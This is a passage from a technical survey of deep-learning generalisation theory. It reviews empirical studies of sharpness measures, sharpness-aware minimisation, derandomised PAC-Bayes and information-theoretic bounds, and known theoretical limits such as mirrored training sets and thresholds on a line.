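| Step size | 0.733 | 0.762 |
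| Weight decay | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Depth | 0.909 | 0.824 |
| Dropout | 0.969 | 0.148 |

For batch size, step size and weight decay, the best sharpness measure predicted test error about as well as the setting alone. The measure's tendency to change with the setting could explain this result. Step size is known to affect sharpness because a large step size keeps training out of the sharpest minima. For dropout, the best measure was of little use, and the two measures that include the norm had negative scores.

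To control for this, Jiang and colleagues calculated how much information a measure adds about which of two networks has the larger gap when up to two of the settings are already known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored 0.054, the highest of the main measures. For comparison, the true gap with a random error of about 5 points added scored 0.050. Sharpness therefore provides a little information beyond any two settings.

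*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a quantity that predicts test error without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights able to classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. If the two classes are far apart, these weights are small and the test error is low, so the norm of the weights predicts the error. But multiplying the weights by 10 after training increases the norm without changing any prediction. The norm and the error are correlated because both depend on how far apart the classes are.

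### Looking for the worst case

Dziugaite and colleagues also objected to averaging because a good average can hide changes in configuration that a measure always gets wrong. They argued that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its weakest prediction. They trained networks on CIFAR10 and SVHN with different step sizes, widths, depths and training-set sizes. For each pair of configurations that differed in one respect, they trained ten networks per configuration from different random seeds and counted how often a measure ranked them wrongly. They left out comparisons where the generalisation gaps were too close to tell apart reliably.

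They tested 24 measures in 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure had at least one pair of configurations that it ranked wrongly with every combination of seeds. This is a harsh test, since one failure among so many pairs shows little about how often a measure fails.

The results for individual settings are more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of more training data. Many were wrong about depth in most cases, though a few PAC-Bayes measures did better. One of these, a flatness measure scaled to the weights, did well when depth rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Width hardly affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after filtering out noise. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered their comparisons, so random variation may have affected some of their scores.

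### Transformers and shifted data

These studies used small convolutional networks trained from scratch. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger models, mostly transformers. They used adaptive sharpness, which scales each perturbation to the size of the weight and so is unaffected by rescaling.

- **Training on ImageNet.** Among 56 vision transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative, depending on whether they first normalised the networks' outputs.
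- **Fine-tuning CLIP.** CLIP is an image model that learned from a much larger dataset of captioned images. Among 72 versions, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet with different settings, sharpness did not identify the most accurate. On shifted test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, the flatter models were consistently worse.
- **Fine-tuning BERT.** They took 50 copies of this language model that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. The correlation never exceeded 0.04, even on a test where the error ranged from 45% to 95%.

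In the CLIP result, step size was a common cause of both flatness and error on unfamiliar images. Larger step sizes led to flatter minima, but they also damaged the features that CLIP had learned from its larger dataset, which help it on unfamiliar images. Flatness therefore appears harmful in fine-tuning, even though it appears helpful when training from scratch, where a large step size often lowers the test error.

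Andriushchenko and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR10, keeping only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), the flatter ones clearly did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, again depending on whether they normalised the outputs. For the transformers, it was as low as −0.68.

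A small model suggests why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. Each input has its own pair of weights, like those in the two-weight model in the last section, and their product is that input's coefficient. With a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and worst-case sharpness to the largest one. Suppose the coefficients (3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) fit the training data equally well. The first set is flatter on average, with a sum of 3 against 4, but the second is flatter in the worst case, with a maximum of 1 against 3. The average-case measure is the better guide to test error when the correct output depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better when it depends about equally on all of them.

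These experiments are strong evidence that sharpness alone is not a general predictor of test error, but weaker evidence against the PAC-Bayes account, in which distance from the prior also matters. A CLIP model whose weights changed little in fine-tuning would be close to a prior centred on the original weights, which could offset greater sharpness. The theorem also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't apply to the shifted test sets.

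### One value for three datasets

Zhang and Louis tested a measure that does include the norm of the weights. It is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{4\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{n}{\delta} + 10},$$

where $\sigma$ is the width of the noise that the network tolerates. This is the measure that scored 0.360 in the study by Jiang and colleagues. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, with training sets of increasing size. The test errors differed clearly between the datasets, but the measure had nearly the same value and the same slope on all three, whether they trained with SGD or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Measures of this kind also barely responded when they corrupted the labels.

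Some training changes that should not have mattered affected the PAC-Bayes measures. With Adam, this measure kept rising after the network had fitted all its training data, while with SGD it stayed flat. Raising Adam's step size from 0.001 to 0.01 changed the order of several PAC-Bayes measures late in the learning curve, with no such change in the test accuracies. The path norm was far less stable. On FashionMNIST, switching from SGD to Adam at the same step size lowered it from about 100,000 to about 0.1, with little effect on test error.

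Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond to a change of optimiser, because different optimisers can find different functions, but only when the change affects the network's predictions. Stability alone is not enough, since the number of weights was among the most stable measures they tested and contains no information about the data.

Full PAC-Bayes certificates do better than the simple measure. Lotfi and colleagues calculated them with the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, and they ranked the three datasets correctly. These certificates include the stochastic network's training error and adjust the noise for each weight. The simple measure uses one noise width for the whole network, chosen to give a fixed training error, so it loses much of the information that distinguishes an easy dataset from a hard one.

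### Sharpness and complexity as two numbers

Dividing the norm by the tolerated noise also fixes how much extra sharpness a smaller norm can offset. Cheng and colleagues avoid this choice by keeping the two quantities separate. If one network has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller gap. If it is lower on only one of them, they make no prediction. Their *Pareto contradiction rate* is the share of predictions that turn out wrong:

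$$\frac{\text{pairs in which the network lower on both has the larger gap}}{\text{pairs in which one network is lower on both}}.$$

Guessing would give a rate of about 50%.

For each combination of architecture, dataset and optimiser, they trained 48 to 60 networks with different step sizes, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum. They kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01 and measured the gap as test loss minus training loss. One of their sharpness measures is the curvature at the trained weights, which describes the effect of very small noise. Another is the average rise in loss under large noise whose standard deviation is half the size of each weight. Both scale with the weights.

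They measured complexity by either the norm of the weights or the *function norm*, the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Any two sets of weights that compute the same function have the same function norm. The table gives contradiction rates for some of their combinations.

| Networks | Weight norm, small noise | Weight norm, large noise | Function norm, small noise | Function norm, large noise |
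|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 without normalisation, SGD | 49.5% | 3.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG-13 without normalisation, SGD | 61.0% | 3.0% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 28.9% | 10.1% | 44.1% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 39.8% | 7.0% | 40.6% | 9.4% |
| Four CIFAR10 architectures together, SGD | 65.6% | 29.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without normalisation, SGD | 51.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% | 31.3% |

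For the first ResNet-18, measuring sharpness with large noise cut the rate from 49.5%, no better than guessing, to 3.4%. The size of the noise usually mattered much more than the choice between average and worst-case sharpness. The function norm was more reliable than the weight norm on a pool of different architectures. But for the WideResNet without normalisation layers, the function norm with large noise still had a rate of 31.3%, and the lowest rate among all sixteen pairs of measures was 27.7%.

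The importance of large noise fits PAC-Bayes theory, because a low KL divergence requires wide noise. A noise level of half each weight's size is also far too large for the Hessian to describe its effect. By contrast, Andriushchenko and colleagues focused on worst-case changes of at most 0.2% of each weight in their ImageNet and CLIP experiments, though they report similar results for other sizes.

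The lowest error rates make the two-number approach look more successful than it is, because pairs on which sharpness and complexity disagree are excluded. If each measure ranked 20% of pairs wrongly and their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of pairs and be wrong on only 6% of those. For the first ResNet-18 in the table, large-noise sharpness alone was wrong for 19.1% of pairs and the function norm alone for 16.2%. The combined error rate was 1.5%, lower than the roughly 4.4% expected from independent errors, but most of the improvement comes from leaving the difficult pairs undecided.

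Measuring the gap in loss instead of errors may also favour the function norm. If we double a network's outputs, its predicted labels stay the same, but the loss on each confident mistake roughly doubles. A network with larger outputs will therefore tend to have a larger gap in loss even if it makes no more mistakes.

### Choosing networks for corrupted images

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, tested whether these measures could help choose a network for degraded images. They trained three kinds of small convolutional network on CIFAR10 and tested them on corrupted or perturbed versions of its test images. They used each measure to pick one network from each of 26 groups, without access to the degraded images. The aim was to pick the network with the smallest difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the degraded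 images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best network in the group to 1 for the worst.

The best sharpness measure had an average score of 0.132 (95% interval 0.084 to 0.188), where lower is better, and another scored 0.144. Choosing the network with the highest accuracy on clean held-out images scored 0.178 (0.111 to 0.255), and choosing at random scored 0.394. Sharpness was therefore useful, but its advantage over ordinary validation is uncertain because the intervals overlap. A small gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since a network can do badly on both kinds of image.

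The average again hid differences between settings. In one architecture, many measures were close to chance when the networks differed in step size, but more reliable when the networks differed in weight decay. Pre-training may explain the contrast with CLIP, where flatter models did worse on shifted data. Nakai and colleagues trained from scratch, so large steps had no pre-trained features to damage.

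### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Another way to test flatness is to train for it. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced an algorithm, SAM, that tries to minimise the highest loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights:

$$\min_w\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} J(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the true maximum at every step would be too slow, so SAM approximates it:

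1. Compute the gradient $g$ on a batch of examples.
2. Move a distance $\rho$ uphill, to $w + \rho g/\lVert g\rVert$. If the loss were a straight slope, this would be the worst point within reach.
3. Compute the gradient at that point.
4. Return to $w$ and take an ordinary downhill step with the new gradient.

Each step of SAM requires two gradients instead of one. Foret and colleagues found that SAM improved test performance on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. It was also about as robust to wrong training labels as methods designed for that purpose.

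Foret and colleagues motivated SAM with a PAC-Bayes theorem whose proof starts from the average training loss under Gaussian noise. Nearly all of the noise falls inside a ball, so one can replace this average with the highest loss in the ball, plus a small correction. The resulting bound is valid but looser. The theorem therefore supports minimizing the average loss under noise at least as strongly as it supports SAM's approach of minimizing the highest loss in the ball.

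The bound is also vacuous at the scale SAM uses, because noise that stays inside such a small ball is very narrow for each weight. With $d$ weights, a prior centred on zero and the best possible prior width, the KL divergence is

$$\frac d2\ln\left(1+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2}{\rho^2}\right).$$

For a million weights with a norm of 30 and $\rho = 0.05$, this is about 6.4 million. With 50,000 examples, the square-root form then allows a gap of 8.

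### A good regulariser and a good explanation

SAM's success shows that seeking flatness can improve training, but not that flatness explains why networks generalise. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between a good regulariser, a quantity that lowers test error when penalised in a particular training setup, and a good explanation, a quantity whose lower values go with better generalisation across many trained networks. For example, penalising the norm of the weights, as weight decay does, often helps, but rescaling can change the norm without changing any prediction.

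A regulariser may also work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. To first order, SAM adds $\rho\lVert g\rVert$ to the loss on each batch, where $g$ is the batch gradient. That changes the whole course of training, as well as the sharpness of the final minimum. Nor does a failed regulariser show that the quantity it penalises is unrelated to test error, since Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty may bring no benefit because the optimiser already keeps that quantity low.

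In their CIFAR10 experiment, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained some of the networks with SAM, and the flattest networks still did not consistently generalise best.

Kaiyue Wen, Zhiyuan Li and Tengyu Ma (2023) proved that the two can come apart, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where each input is a string of +1s and −1s and the label is the product of the first two entries. The outcome depended on small details of the architecture:

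- **Hidden units without bias terms.** All the flattest solutions generalise, and so does SAM.
- **Hidden units with bias terms.** A bias lets a hidden unit respond to a single training example. Some of the flattest solutions memorise the training set and fail on new data, and in experiments SAM failed as well.
- **A simple normalisation layer.** Some of the flattest solutions again fail on new data, but SAM found ones that generalise.

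With the normalisation layer, low sharpness alone can't explain SAM's success, because equally flat solutions can fail to generalise. Something else about how SAM trains must lead it to solutions that generalise, and Wen and colleagues don't identify it.

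## Do the bounds cover networks trained and used without noise?

Most practitioners train networks without adding Gaussian noise and use one fixed set of weights for every prediction. Apart from compression bounds, the guarantees so far apply only when noise is added in training or in prediction.

Theorists have tried to remove this requirement by adding noise only in the proof, or by *derandomisation*, which converts a bound for a stochastic network into one for a fixed network. Both approaches give valid theorems, but so far their guarantees for deep networks have been vacuous or untested.

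### The cost of a single point

Let the prior be a Gaussian of width $\sigma_P$, and let $Q$ be a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ around the trained weights, a distance $D$ from the prior's centre. With $d$ weights, the KL divergence is

$$\frac{D^2}{2\sigma_P^2} + d\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_P}{\sigma} - \frac12 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_P^2}\right).$$

The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. With a million weights, each tenfold reduction in $\sigma$ adds about 2.3 million to the divergence. A fixed network has $\sigma = 0$, so its divergence is infinite.

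Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the divergence finite but still large. With a uniform prior and 32 bits per weight, each weight adds about 22 nats, so a million weights add about 22 million. Without noise, the final weights are an exact function of the data and the starting point, so their mutual information with continuous data can also be infinite.

### Noise that exists only in the proof

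Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave SGD as it is and compare it with an imaginary noisy copy:

$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \tilde w_t - \eta\, g_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient at the real, noiseless weights $w_t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise of width $s$. The copy equals the real weights plus the noise added so far, which has width $\sigma = s\sqrt N$ after $N$ steps. Because every step of the copy is noisy, the step-by-step analysis of Langevin dynamics applies to it.

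The last step of the proof returns from the copy to the real network, at a cost that depends on how much the noise changes the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average generalisation gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{\eta^2}{s^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V_t+\Gamma_t\right]} \;+\; \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta_{\text{test}}-\Delta_{\text{train}}\right]\right|.$$

$V_t$ is the squared distance between the batch gradient and the average gradient on fresh data. $\Gamma_t$ measures how much the accumulated noise would change that average gradient. $\Delta_{\text{test}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ are the average rises in test and training loss when noise of width $\sigma$ is added to the final weights. The bound therefore depends on both training noise and flatness. More imaginary noise lowers the first term and raises the second, and a flat minimum allows more of it.

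Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed $\Gamma_t$ and solved for the best noise level. They assume that noise does not lower the test loss on average, and they measure $V_t$ from an average gradient that does not depend on the current weights. If $T$ is the Hessian trace at the final weights, their bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is about

$$0.95\left(\frac{T}{n}\cdot N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\eta^2V_t\right)^{1/3}.$$

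This is the cube-root formula for flat minima, with $N\sum_t\eta^2V_t$ in place of the squared distance $D^2$. The replacement can make the bound much larger. With 10,000 steps of size 0.01 and $V_t = 1$, it equals 10,000, as if the weights had moved a distance of 100. For a trace of 10 and 50,000 examples, the bound is then 1.19, whereas a distance of 7 would give 0.20. Gradient deviations in random directions would move the weights a distance of only about 1, but the formula treats them as if they all pointed in the same direction.

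Neu and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't depend on the path. Its first term is $D/(2\sigma\sqrt n)$, where $D$ is now the root-mean-square distance between two networks trained on independent datasets. They consider this bound much weaker for SGD, because they bound the distance by adding up differences between gradients. Measuring the distance directly could give a much smaller value.

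Wang and Mao tested their formula on a small network for MNIST and on AlexNet for CIFAR10. When they varied the width of the network or the share of random labels, the estimated bound followed the trend of the actual gap. The bound fell as the networks grew wider. Raising the step size increased the path term and reduced the flatness term, and raising the batch size did the reverse. With noisy labels, $V_t$ first fell, then rose as the network began to memorise, and then fell again.

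They also used the flatness term as a training penalty, averaging the loss over several noisy copies of the weights. On CIFAR100, this raised the accuracy of a VGG16 from 72.2% to 75.1%. A method that instead penalises the highest loss at nearby weights reached 74.4%.

Neu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound improves with larger batches, even though large batches often generalise worse in practice, and that it does not explain why SGD reaches solutions that generalise. The noise and step sizes must follow schedules fixed before training. For a single pass with small batches and the usual step size of order $1/\sqrt n$, the bound does not shrink as the dataset grows.

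The flatness term is the difference between how much noise raises the training loss and how much it raises the test loss, so it can be small even at a sharp minimum if both rise equally. As the noise becomes infinitely wide, the noisy copy no longer depends on the data and this difference becomes the generalisation gap itself, which makes the bound true but uninformative. Bounding the two rises separately avoids this, but requires the loss to be flat on both training and fresh data.

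### Gradient descent on convex problems

Stochastic convex optimisation is a useful test for these methods because theorists know the best possible rate. The loss on each example is convex with a slope of at most $L$, and the weights stay within a distance $R$ of the origin. With about $n^2$ suitably small steps, plain gradient descent comes within a constant times $LR/\sqrt n$ of the lowest possible test loss, in any number of dimensions. No algorithm has a better worst-case rate. The usual proof that gradient descent achieves this rate relies on stability.

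Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, show that mutual-information and PAC-Bayes bounds cannot prove this rate. They first derive a version for this setting, $LR\sqrt{2I/n}$ for mutual information $I$, and give an algorithm for which it is tight to within a factor of 2. They then construct a problem where gradient descent generalises well but its weights reveal the training set:

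1. Each example is a very long string of fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1. Where an example has a 1, the loss pulls the corresponding weight towards zero. Another term in the loss nudges weights away from zero.
2. The string is so long that about $1.5n^2$ positions are 0 in every training example. Nothing pulls those weights back, so each ends one step length from zero, while all the others end much closer.
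3. The final weights therefore mark these positions. A training example has a 0 at every one of them, but a fresh example has a 0 at only about half. Anyone who sees the weights can tell which examples were in the training set.

The marked weights are so small that they barely affect the loss, but the mutual information is at least of order $n^3$. The conditional version measures only information about which example in each of $n$ pairs was used for training, but it is still of order $n$, so neither bound shrinks with more data.

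Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights does not help. With 10 examples, the construction has 153,600 weights, and the marked ones are about 0.014 from zero. Noise of that width would hide the marks, but it would also move the full set of weights a distance of 5.5, and the permitted region has a radius of 1. Noise weak enough to preserve the loss leaves the marks readable. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no noise width works for large $n$, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution. They extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds with the oracle prior, so a better fixed prior would not solve the problem.

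The theorem shows that robustness to Gaussian noise cannot fully explain why gradient descent generalises, but it doesn't show that such bounds must be loose for real networks. It is a worst-case result, and its construction needs about $2\times10^{34}$ weights for 100 examples. It also covers only noise of equal strength in every direction, added to the final weights.

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that the fault lies in measuring information about every detail of the weights. They note that an earlier bound, which first discards some of this detail, gives a rate of order $1/n$ on the construction of Haghifam and colleagues. Their own method handles several later counterexamples:

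1. Project the weights onto a random subspace with far fewer dimensions.
2. Round the result, and measure how much information it carries about the training set.
3. Project back to the full space, and add the average change in the generalisation gap to the bound.

This gives a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ on those counterexamples, where ordinary conditional mutual-information bounds fail. The method works because the number of dimensions in the counterexamples grows rapidly with $n$, and much of the information the weights contain about the data does not affect the gap. These rates are for average gaps on specially constructed problems, so they are not certificates for trained networks.

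### Margins and noise resilience

The oldest way to derandomise a bound uses the *margin*, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If an example's margin is large, the network will still classify it correctly after a small change to the scores.

In 2018, Behnam Neyshabur, Srinadh Bhojanapalli and Nathan Srebro applied this idea to deep networks in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*. Suppose that weight noise changes every output score by less than $\gamma/4$ on every possible input. The margin then changes by less than $\gamma/2$, which allows a chain of three comparisons:

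1. If the fixed network misclassifies a fresh example, each noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on it.
2. A PAC-Bayes bound relates how often noisy copies have such small margins on fresh data to how often they do on training data.
3. If a noisy copy has a margin below $\gamma/2$ on a training example, the fixed network has a margin below $\gamma$.

The fixed network's test error is therefore at most the fraction of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$, plus the PAC-Bayes allowance. Gaussian noise occasionally exceeds any limit, so the proof discards the draws that change the scores too much. Discarding up to half of all draws roughly doubles the KL divergence at worst.

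The weakness is that the noise must be harmless on every possible input. A disturbance in the first layer could grow by the largest stretching factor of each later layer, so the permitted noise shrinks as the product of these factors grows. For ten layers that can each double a signal, the product is 1,024. Arora, Ge and colleagues found that real networks usually damp noise instead. The product also ranked networks poorly in the study by Jiang and colleagues.

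In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter removed the product. They measure how well each layer withstands noise on the training data, then use PAC-Bayes layer by layer to show that the same resilience holds on fresh data. But their analysis requires that noise does not switch any ReLU unit on or off, so the bound grows as the smallest input to any unit on any training example approaches zero. With 1,000 units and 50,000 examples, there are 50 million such inputs. If their typical size is about 1, the smallest is likely to be around $10^{-8}$. In *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022), Clerico, Farghly and colleagues note that this makes the bound vacuous in practice.

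### One draw from the posterior

A *single-draw* bound covers one network drawn from $Q$, instead of the average over $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over both the training set and the draw of $w$,

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat L(w)\Vert L(w)\right) \le \frac{\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{n}.$$

This bound uses the log-ratio of the posterior and prior densities at the drawn weights $w$ instead of the average log-ratio, which is the KL divergence. The proof applies Markov's inequality to the training set and the drawn weights together, so the bound covers a network that uses the same drawn weights for every prediction.

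The guarantee covers weights drawn from $Q$, not the trained weights at its centre, and in a large network the two can be far apart. Nor does it cover a network chosen by redrawing until a good one turns up. But if $Q$ is the distribution that training produces, the drawn network is the result of one training run.

### Tracking the density from a random start

Training usually begins from random Gaussian weights, so even noiseless gradient descent has a random result. Clerico and colleagues therefore take the distribution $\rho_0$ of the starting weights as the prior and the distribution of the final weights as the posterior. The single-draw bound needs only the posterior density at the weights the run reached, which one can calculate by following the run.

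Picture a small cloud of starting points around $w_0$. Where the loss curves upwards, gradient descent draws neighbouring points together, which raises the density. In continuous time, the logarithm of the density rises at a rate equal to the Hessian's trace $T$. After time $t$, the bound is therefore

$$\mathrm{kl}\left(\hat L(w_t)\Vert L(w_t)\right) \le \frac1n\left[\ln\frac{\rho_0(w_0)}{\rho_0(w_t)} + \int_0^t T(w_s)\,ds + \ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right].$$

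The first term is small if the final weights would also have been plausible starting weights. For a Gaussian start, it depends on how much the norm of the weights has grown. The second term measures flatness along the whole path rather than at the final weights.

If the trace averages 10 over 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the second term is about 1,000. With 50,000 examples, no training errors and no growth in the norm, the test error is then at most 2%. Zhang, Li and Ju measured a trace of 4,100 for a network fine-tuned on CIFAR10, which would raise the second term to 410,000 and the bound to above 99.9%.

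The bound also worsens as long as training continues. Even after a run has settled into a minimum, each step adds $\eta T$, because the cloud keeps shrinking towards a point. One must choose the stopping time in advance, or choose it from a list of $K$ times and add $\ln K$.

For real gradient steps, the theorem requires every Hessian eigenvalue along the path to stay below $1/(2\eta)$. Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the largest one typically rises to $2/\eta$, four times the limit. Momentum causes a more serious problem. With a momentum of 0.9, each step shrinks the volume of the cloud, in the joint space of weights and velocities, by a factor of $0.9^d$. For a million weights, this adds about 105,000 to the bound at every step. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, but a shrinking cloud means a rising density.)

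Clerico and colleagues did not evaluate the bound on trained networks, so its tightness in practice is unknown. Its advantages are that it needs no noise except the random initialization and that it holds with high probability for the network one actually trained.

### Smooth losses

The newest method drops both margins and extra randomness. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an exact identity for the network $w$ at the centre of $Q$:

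$$L(w)-\hat L(w) = \left[L(Q)-\hat L(Q)\right] + \left[\hat L(Q)-\hat L(w)\right] - \left[L(Q)-L(w)\right].$$

The first bracket is the stochastic network's gap, which an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound limits. The other two brackets compare how much the noise raises the training loss with how much it raises the test loss. The same difference appears in the bound of Neu and colleagues, but Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound it with high probability for all weights up to a given norm at once.

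If the loss and the network are smooth, the effect of noise changes only gradually as the weights change. The difference then shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, with a constant that depends on the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs. This is an advantage over the simple flatness bound, where the rise in training loss, $\sigma^2T/2$, does not shrink with more data unless one also reduces the noise. A margin-based method by Arindam Banerjee and colleagues has a similar term. The smoothness condition excludes ReLU networks.

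They tested the bound on MNIST networks with one smooth hidden layer. At the true sample size, both the optimised bound and the margin bound they compared it with were 1. To compare the two, they evaluated both as if MNIST had 6 billion or 100 billion training examples, although it has 60,000. At the smaller of two step sizes, quadrupling the width then multiplied their bound by about 1.5 and the margin bound by about 2.9, while the test error fell slightly. These figures are still optimistic, because the calculation used the largest derivatives seen during training instead of the worst-case derivatives in the theorem.

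### Mirrored training sets

A *uniform convergence* bound limits the gap for every predictor in a class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter showed that such bounds can be vacuous even if the class contains only the predictors that the algorithm finds on typical training sets. Their result suggests that many derandomised bounds would fail even with tighter proofs.

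Their simplest example is a linear classifier. One part of each input carries the label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and the rest is Gaussian noise spread over very many dimensions. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds up all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

In one case with 1,000 training examples and a million noise dimensions, the signal is $2y/\sqrt{1{,}000}$ and the noise has a squared length of about 32. On a fresh example, the signal adds 4 to the score of the correct label and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the test error is about 4 in 100,000. On a training example, the classifier has stored that example's noise, which adds another 32 to the score.

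Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set, while keeping the signals and labels, gives a mirrored set. On this set, the stored noise counts against the correct label, so the score is about $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the mirrored set was exactly as likely to be the training set as the original. A bound that covers all typical training sets, and all classifiers trained on them, must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1.

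Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a wide ReLU network trained by SGD to separate two concentric spheres. They also found that several published bounds rose with more training data, even though the test error fell.

The argument applies to two-sided bounds, which also limit how far the training error can exceed the test error. The margin and noise-resilience bounds are two-sided because they hold for all weights at once and their proofs work in both directions. The smoothness-based bound also limits its correction term for all weights at once, so the argument should apply to it too.

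The theorem does not apply to single-draw bounds such as that of Clerico and colleagues, which cover a training set only together with the network trained on it. But these bounds are not necessarily tight. Suppose the classifier in the example starts from Gaussian weights instead of zero. Their standard deviation can be at most about 0.5, or they would swamp the signal. The training step has a squared length of about 36,000, so the log-ratio in the single-draw bound is about 72,000, or 72 nats per example, which makes the bound vacuous.

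A Gaussian posterior centred on the trained weights fails in the same way. A good stochastic classifier still exists in this example. If the posterior depends on the training data only through the signal weight and keeps the narrow prior on the noise weights, the KL divergence can be a few nats.

Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this idea in a 2020 reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They compare the trained predictor with a simpler surrogate that leaves out the harmless details of the training set. Uniform convergence explains why the surrogate generalises, and a separate argument shows that the trained predictor does about as well as the surrogate on fresh data. That argument requires knowledge of the data distribution, so it can explain why the trained predictor generalises but can't certify that it does.

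### Thresholds on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds fail on some tasks that are very easy to learn. Roi Livni and Shay Moran gave the best-known example in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020). The inputs are points on a line, and a hidden threshold separates negative points on the left from positive ones on the right. A learner that puts its threshold anywhere between the two groups needs only about $1/\varepsilon$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$. Livni and Moran proved that for every such learner and every fixed prior, some data distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large.

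The idea is easiest to see for learners that output a random threshold. A fixed prior can't give substantial probability to every short interval, so some interval has a prior probability of, say, $10^{-10{,}000}$. If half the data lie at its left end, labelled negative, and half at its right end, labelled positive, any threshold outside the interval gets half the data wrong. A posterior with an error of at most 5% must therefore place at least 90% of its probability inside the interval, which requires a KL divergence from the prior of about 20,700. A still less probable interval makes the divergence larger, even though the task is trivial once the learner has seen both points.

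For learners that may return other kinds of classifier, the proof uses Ramsey theory, which studies the patterns that must appear in any large enough structure. This yields a large set of positions on which the learner's output depends almost only on the order of the points.

The distribution in this theorem depends on the prior and needs positions of unlimited precision. With 32-bit numbers and a uniform prior over all possible thresholds, the KL divergence from the prior is at most 22 nats. For 50,000 examples and no training errors, the test error is then at most 0.06%. The theorem rules out a PAC-Bayes explanation that works for every distribution, but PAC-Bayes can still be useful for thresholds in practice.

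Data-dependent priors also avoid the problem. One can choose a threshold using half the data, put all the mass of both $P$ and $Q$ on it, and test it on the other half. The KL divergence is then zero, but this is just a held-out test.

Conditional bounds avoid this problem without setting data aside. They use a hypothetical set of $2n$ points, half of which form the training set, and let the prior depend on all the points but not on which half was used. Given these points, a learner that puts its threshold at the smallest positive training example has at most $2n+1$ possible outputs, however close together the points are. With $n = 50{,}000$, the conditional mutual information is at most $\ln 100{,}001$, or about 11.5. The basic conditional bound that Sefidgaran and colleagues quote, $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{CMI}/n}$, limits the average gap to about 2 percentage points. Haghifam and colleagues point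 out that conditional methods recover optimal rates for such classification tasks when a perfect classifier exists, in sharp contrast to their own result for gradient descent.

### Tightness for every algorithm

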